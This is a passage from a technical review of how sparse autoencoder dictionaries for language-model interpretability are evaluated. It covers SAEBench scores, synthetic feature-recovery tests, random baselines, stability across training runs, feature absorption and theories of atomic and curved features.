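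They found a real case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as Cunningham and colleagues. The text mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model should name the other as the recipient. They used an optimisation procedure to search the MLP neurons of layer 8 for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened that preference, although it should have reduced it at least as much if the layer normally carried this information. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect of patching along it fell to 13.5%.

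The same procedure worked much better in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along one direction there reversed the preference on average, as did patching the whole stream. Makelov and colleagues also traced how later attention blocks use this direction, which is stronger evidence than the change in output alone.

The misleading direction came from a search for large effects. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its directions by reconstructing activations, so the example doesn't show that latents usually have this fault. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps those with the largest effects could run into the same problem.

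### Predicting, controlling and being used

The three coordinates of the small network separate three properties that people often run together when they call a latent "the feature for" something.

| Coordinate | Differs between A and B, so predicts the output | Changes the output when edited | Carries the difference normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
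| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Activating texts and detection scores are evidence about the first property, and interventions about the second. Neither is enough for the third.

A feature can also predict a network's output without controlling it. A network that output only the third coordinate would give the same outputs for A and B as the network above, but setting the second coordinate to 1 would not change its output. Observing the two networks on A and B therefore can't show whether that edit would have an effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which it doesn't vary in the data, records of activations and outputs alone can't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect.

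Access to the model's weights solves this part of the problem, because researchers can compute the gradient ∇F, which measures how the output F responds to a small change in each coordinate. The predicted effect of switching off latent j at one token is then

−z_j (d_j·∇F)

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with those of linear probes, simple formulas fitted to the observed activations and outputs, on dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among latents whose removal had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, while probes did so 17–35% of the time. The probes did worse than random guessing probably in part because they read only the last token, so they predict no change when a latent is active only earlier in the text.

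In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked as most important barely changed that probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. This example was chosen after the results were known, but on prompts held back for testing, latents selected by gradient also had larger effects than those selected by correlation or by probes.

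A gradient estimates what an edit would do, so it can still pick out a direction like the second coordinate, which the network could use but doesn't. To show that a model uses a latent, researchers also need to find the later components that read it on ordinary inputs and check that blocking this route removes the effect. If the goal is only to change the model's behaviour, it may be enough that editing the latent does so.

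An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, because a model may carry the same information in two places. Suppose the output is the larger of two latents, and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the output falls to 0 only when both are set to 0. Someone who tested one latent at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

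## Do good scores show that a dictionary has found real features?

Testing latents one at a time is slow, so researchers who compare whole dictionaries rely on summary scores. Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so each score instead measures something that a dictionary of real features should do well. In 2025 and 2026, several teams found that dictionaries that had missed most of the features or were partly random could also score well.

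The most common score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned x̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Researchers report L0 alongside this score because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are active.

Researchers also report the damage to the model's predictions when x̂ replaces x, often as a share:

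loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the score is 97%, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is large for a language model. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but using its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss by as much as cutting the training compute by 90% would. Neither figure is evidence about whether the latents match features.

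Sparse probing comes closer to testing whether a dictionary has found real features. Researchers take text labelled for a concept, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and find the k latents whose average values differ most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means one latent tracks the concept well. Gao and colleagues used a similar test on 61 labelled text datasets, and warned that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

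### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures into what became the standard test suite.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstructions in place |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a description which texts activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify a labelled concept |
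| Feature absorption | How often the main latents for a first letter miss words that start with it |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology and keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
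| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

They applied the suite to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, and the rankings depended heavily on the measure. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK. The standard ReLU design was worst on loss recovered, but with more than 200 latents active it had the best single-latent probing scores. Going from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and interpretability, but it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders.

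Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. But when the measures disagree, someone still has to decide which to trust, and a test on a real language model can't settle that.

### Tests where the features are known

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has found the real features by training it on artificial activations built from known ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They compared each true feature with the nearest decoder column by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

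In the more realistic version, some features were present in about 6% of activations and others in only 3 per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, as theory predicts. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. In that version, BatchTopK had a decoder column with a similarity above 0.8 for just 3 of the 3,200 features, yet it explained about 67% of the variance.

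A dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct well partly because some features occur far more often than others. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing typical activations, but explained variance is almost no help in finding a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour.

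Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations should be even harder than their test, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their test is harder in another way, because its active features overlap more. If feature directions are random and features are equally strong, overlaps among 20 active features in 100 dimensions add an error of about 0.44 to each reading, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain much of the variance and still recover the real features poorly.

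TopK's success also depends on choosing the right k. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), using 128 known features and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. According to the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Chen and colleagues proposed a different training method, Group Bias Adaptation, which adjusts the latents' biases to control how often each one is active. They proved that it recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model. In their experiment, it recovered 100% of the features when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones and 3.9% when they did not. The right settings for these methods depend on how many features are active and how often each one occurs, which nobody knows for a real model.

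*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test that includes some of the structure Korznikov and colleagues left out. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features to find.

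They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which is high only if the detector catches most occurrences of the feature and raises few false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The labels gave those classifiers a large advantage, but their success shows that a single weighted sum of the activations can detect a feature well. All the features in this test are linear directions, so nonlinear features can't explain the dictionaries' errors.

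Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. When directions overlap more, a flexible search has more ways to rebuild an activation from the wrong directions.

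The two teams disagree about which design recovers features best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 100 latents active, it explained 84% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.375, compared with 0.825 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU but did not test plain TopK. The teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so neither ranking is well established.

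### Dictionaries with random parts

For a real model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three versions that limit what training can change. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder columns stay at random directions and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder column can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher. If the usual scores reflect learned features, fully trained dictionaries should score much higher than these three versions.

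They report that baselines score about the same as fully trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL editing. But the three baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives scores for BatchTopK dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
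|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

One version ties with full training on editing and another nearly ties on probing, but each is well behind on the other task. Across three sites in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

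The probing gaps also look larger when compared with a raw residual stream baseline. Karvonen and colleagues found that the stream's best single coordinate scores 0.65 at the same layer. If the two set-ups are comparable, full training improves on that score by 0.07 and the soft-frozen version by 0.01.

Some of the editing ties mean little. RAVEL averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of the Llama dictionaries explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Only the tie at layer 12 of Gemma needs explaining, because both scores there are well above 0.5.

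That tie involves the soft-frozen dictionary, so it matters how random such a dictionary is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the dictionary could hardly have learned real feature directions. But a column can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, a decoder column has the form

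d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature direction g is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to r, so training can set u close to g. The column then has a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, while two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it alone determines which texts activate a latent. Interpretability and probing scores depend on those texts, so near-random decoder columns don't imply random scores on either test.

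Further runs support this reading for some of the scores. A decoder frozen at the same kind of random directions explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.56 on editing. Letting its columns move until their similarity to their starting directions fell to 0.95 raised these scores to 69% and 0.68, although the learned part of each column had a length of at most 0.31. With a limit of 0.8, the scores were 79% and 0.73. A small learned component therefore makes a large difference to both scores. Single-latent probing hardly changed across the three settings, scoring 0.67, 0.64 and 0.66, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' complaint that the probing test is insensitive to what the decoder learns.

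The frozen encoder is a better test of whether interpretable latents can arise by chance, because the direction each latent responds to is random. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which is more than one might expect but well short of a fully trained dictionary, whose latents averaged 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that dictionaries might represent concepts through groups of latents. They note that even with five latents, the best frozen version was only 3–8% behind full training. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. The evidence supports that narrower conclusion. A good score on one of these tests doesn't show that a dictionary has learned real features, but full training usually beats the partly random versions.

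### Dictionaries trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on them. In one variant, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and in another, they used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

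In the largest model, descriptions of latents scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was often similar too. In the smallest models the trained version scored higher, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

The latents of an untrained model can be interpretable because text has structure of its own. A random network still turns the word "lock" into roughly the same activation each time, so a latent can respond to that word and a description of it can be accurate. More generally, suppose the input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying by random weights W gives

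Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse code z with different directions. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the results in full-sized models.

They did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t, the entropy

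−Σ p_t ln p_t

measures how widely the activity is spread. It is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 1.39 for a latent that responds equally to four. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed lower, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because it was also high for the meaningless control, but a dictionary that does well on both is harder to explain away. Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than those for random ones.

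### How reliable the scores are

Part of the problem is that the tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures, including a newer form of sparse probing. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. For single-latent probing, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and full training is only 0.03, although averaging three runs makes it somewhat more trustworthy. The newer probing test uses 113 sets of labelled text instead of five, and two single scores on it need to differ by only 0.004.

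SCR and TPP had worse problems. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Chanin also used SynthSAEBench to build a perfect dictionary, whose latents were 4,096 of the true features. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin recommends that researchers drop both measures. This makes the lead of Matryoshka autoencoders in the original SAEBench results less convincing, because SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which they did best.

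Sparse probing was more reliable. When the artificial dictionaries were large enough to cover the concept being tested, their probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely their directions matched the true features. But the test became too easy with 16 latents. Nearly every dictionary then scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because both need real text or a real language model.

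Chanin then compared four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each set of runs. Many published improvements are about as small as the differences between these variants, so some may be due to chance.

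### Proposals for stricter evaluation

Korznikov and colleagues propose that researchers introducing a new design should also train the three frozen versions on the same data and with the same settings. They should test all of them on every measure used to support the design, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap between the new design and each frozen version separately for each measure. A study would need about four times as much computation, but it would show how much of each score depends on what the dictionary has learned. Random language models would be a useful addition because they expose a different problem.

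In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give a mathematical guarantee about reconstruction, in the form of an upper limit on the original model's loss. They calculate the limit by adding three measurements on new text, with allowances for sampling error: the model's loss with reconstructions that use only latents seen in an earlier sample, the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, and how often an input uses a latent outside that sample. They count the guarantee as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which it was for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This test is easy to pass, since guessing equally among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. They say the guarantee does not cover whether individual latents are meaningful.

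Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what a dictionary is for. If people are to explain a model's behaviour in terms of latents, they argue, each latent should stand for one concept, no two should duplicate each other, and together they should cover everything the layer represents. No latents should be dead, and few should be active at once. Most benchmarks check the first of these by averaging interpretability over latents, with each one counting equally. Zhang and Wang object that some latents matter much more than others. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity:

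dominance of latent j = z_j / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Across hundreds of dictionaries, each with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input. If those ten scored 0.5 for interpretability and 9,990 others scored 0.9, the plain average would still be 0.90, but weighting by dominance would lower it to 0.87. Zhang and Wang found such a drop in practice when they gave dominant latents more weight. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates. A high average can therefore hide poor latents among those an explanation is most likely to use. Dominance measures only size, though, and a latent with a large value may have little effect on what the model does next.

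## Do different training runs find the same features?

Researchers can also check a dictionary by training the autoencoder again from different random weights. If the latents match features that the model really has, the new dictionary should be much the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that different starting weights often lead to different dictionaries.

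Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Because latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this criterion, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,072 latents on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B.

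The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and was still about 35% with nine runs. When two runs were compared, latents without a match were less interpretable on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

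Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder column with a similarity of 0.7 or more to that latent's column, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then repeated the test with other sparsity rules.

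| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with standard penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with standard penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 3.8% |

The old ReLU recipe is the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Its worse reconstruction explains only part of this, because at an explained variance of about 0.86 it still has more stable latents than TopK. Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents, but in the main TopK set-up that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

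The unstable latents also contribute less to the model's performance. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and prediction. Their descriptions also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

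Checking whether latents recur across runs can expose a problem that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across runs, though many could still score well on detection. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone doesn't validate a latent's meaning. The sparsity objective pushes every run in the same direction, so different runs can make the same mistake.

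### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting in a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three narrower latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splits in how the Gemma Scope dictionaries represent the first letter of a word. One dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent and then on the best two, and counted a split if the second latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm, since anyone looking for tokens that start with L in either case can use both latents.

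Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for layer 3, one latent looks like a detector for words starting with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activation gives the right letter. A latent for variants of the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder column has a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

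To find out whether this affects the model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma for the first letters of words and compared the logit of the correct letter with the average for the other letters. For "short", switching off the "short" latent reduced this gap far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter from the "short" latent.

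A little algebra shows why training favours this arrangement. Let g₁ be the direction for a general feature and g₂ the direction for a specific one that never occurs without it. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. For any δ between 0 and 1, use these two latents:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General | g₁ − δg₂ | g₁ |
| Specific | g₂ | g₂ + δg₁ |

If only the general feature is present, the code is (1, 0), which is correct. If both are present, the code is (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is

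(1 − δ)g₁ + (g₂ + δg₁) = g₁ + g₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but as δ rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the code falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the penalty. At δ = 1, the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present. In this proof by Chanin and colleagues, the second decoder column can grow longer than 1, which the standard recipe forbids. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds.

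Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes their place. They also couldn't apply the test beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to a later token.

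Absorption probably isn't the main reason that runs differ. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption decreases when more latents can be active and increases with longer training. If it were the main reason, the overlap between runs should increase with more active latents and decrease with longer training, but they found the opposite.

### Is there a definitive list of features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary could be the definitive list of a model's features. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones). Their main test used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

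To test whether the smaller dictionaries were complete, they copied latents into them from larger ones. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 latents with low similarity to everything in the 768-latent one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Adding latents with a similarity above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same content twice.

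To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder columns of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second autoencoder used about four of its latents to rebuild each column. It rebuilt the column for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

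The sparsity penalty can produce latents that combine several features, even when those features are independent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object, but each object activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, each object activates only one. A "blue square" latent therefore lowers the penalty without adding any information.

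There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that latents are compounds. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the direction for Einstein could overlap with the one for science simply because the model places related features close together. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They also kept L0 between 35 and 44 while the number of latents grew 128-fold, which matters for the opposing view.

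### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a fixed list of features that dictionaries recover a part at a time. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that for every text t, the activation is

x(t) = A z(t)

A has M columns of length 1, which they call atoms. The code z(t) has at most K non-zero entries, none of them negative. The atoms must also be distinct enough that, for some constant γ > 0,

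‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

Two codes with K active entries each can differ in at most 2K places, so this condition ensures that different codes give different activations. The pentagon of five features in a plane fails this condition when two features can be present together, because a pair can produce the same activation as a single feature.

The uniqueness theorem considers a rival dictionary B with codes u(t). It has m columns, at most k of them active at once, and meets the same kind of distinctness condition. Suppose that the texts include every combination of K atoms at sufficiently varied strengths, and that the rival is also exact, so B u(t) = A z(t) for every text. If

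k < K, or (m = M and k = K), or (m < M and k < 2K)

then B and u are the same as A and z, apart from the order of the columns. So no exact dictionary can manage with a lower limit on active latents than K, and one with fewer columns needs a limit of at least 2K. Peng and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so any doubt concerns whether real models meet the assumptions.

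Real dictionaries are inexact and probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Consider a dictionary with m latents that allows K to be active and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It recovers, to a chosen accuracy, every atom with

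p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. This agrees with the artificial tests in which autoencoders recovered mainly the most frequent features. It also leaves room for runs to disagree about rare ones.

The guarantee is weak, however. If the share of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's width, so making the dictionary 32 times wider raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that no atom always comes with another, but "short" always comes with "starts with S".

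A third theorem covers families made up of a parent atom and two children. Here the directions are no longer unique, because for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

where a₁ is the parent and a₂ a child. But both versions have the same latents active on the same texts, and the theorem says that a large enough dictionary recovers these patterns for parents and children alike.

The result requires that the child can be stronger than the parent. If the two always had equal strength, λ could also be −1, and the parent's latent would drop to zero whenever the child was present, which is absorption. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in a small artificial model with the standard penalty. When parent and child were both present at strength 1, the parent's latent had an activation of only 0.22, so varying the strength made absorption less complete but didn't prevent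 it.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that common features persist as dictionaries grow. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at a similarity threshold of 0.7. Matching latents by when they were active, rather than by direction, gave 60% and 66%. The more common a feature was, the more likely it was to persist, as the theory predicts.

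They also expected dictionaries trained on different data to share the features common to both datasets. They trained 16,384-latent dictionaries on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of directions matched. At most 15% of principal components matched, and typically about 1%, so similar data alone don't explain the overlap.

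The most surprising prediction is that broad features lost to splitting should return in still larger dictionaries. The team explains this by comparing latents to molecules made of atoms. With one latent for pets, dogs and cats, the best choice is a general pet direction with a little of each animal mixed in. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, the atoms "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own latent.

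They tested this on word beginnings, places and species. Recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents when averaged over each level of these hierarchies. For the Gemini latent that best matches the beginning "a", the table gives the share of texts with each longer beginning on which it was active.

| Latents in dictionary | Active latents allowed | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
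| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent reappears in the largest dictionary, but that dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the same number in the smaller dictionaries, the broad latent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for an effect of width. The persistence result is more secure, since it also held with 128 active latents at every width.

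### Concepts that lie on curves

Bhalla and colleagues offer a different explanation for unstable latents. In their view, some concepts are curved surfaces, or manifolds, and an activation is the sum of one point from each active surface. A straight feature direction is then the simplest case.

They found such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by varying one detail in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature outside. Days of the week formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the day names in the model's answer, so the shapes affect the output. Fixed sentences make the shapes easier to see than ordinary text would.

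A dictionary can represent a curve in three ways:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the curve, and together they reconstruct every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, like tiles, and few are active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents cover the curve, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

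A circle shows why this could make runs differ. The three directions from the earlier example, spaced 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct every point on a circle around the origin, using at most two at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that can do the same, and if the points are spread evenly around the circle, both dictionaries have the same average penalty. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries have a similarity of only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as shared.

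Bhalla and colleagues give a condition under which capture is certain. Suppose that a curve lies in a k-dimensional space spanned by exactly k decoder columns, and that the dictionary reconstructs the curve with small error. Let μ be the largest overlap, in absolute cosine similarity, between any two columns in the dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then an ideal sparse search uses those k columns for the whole curve, with an error of about the same order. For a curve in two dimensions, every overlap must be below 1/3, and for one in three dimensions, below 1/5.

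The condition applies to one curve at a time. For whole activations with 64 active latents, the same rule would require every overlap to be below 1/127, or about 0.008. No set of 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions can meet this requirement, since at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015. Sparse codes can still be recoverable when the rule fails, and the distinctness condition of Peng and colleagues is less demanding, but the theorem guarantees nothing about dictionaries of the size people train.

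Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents on them. The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four latents active. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

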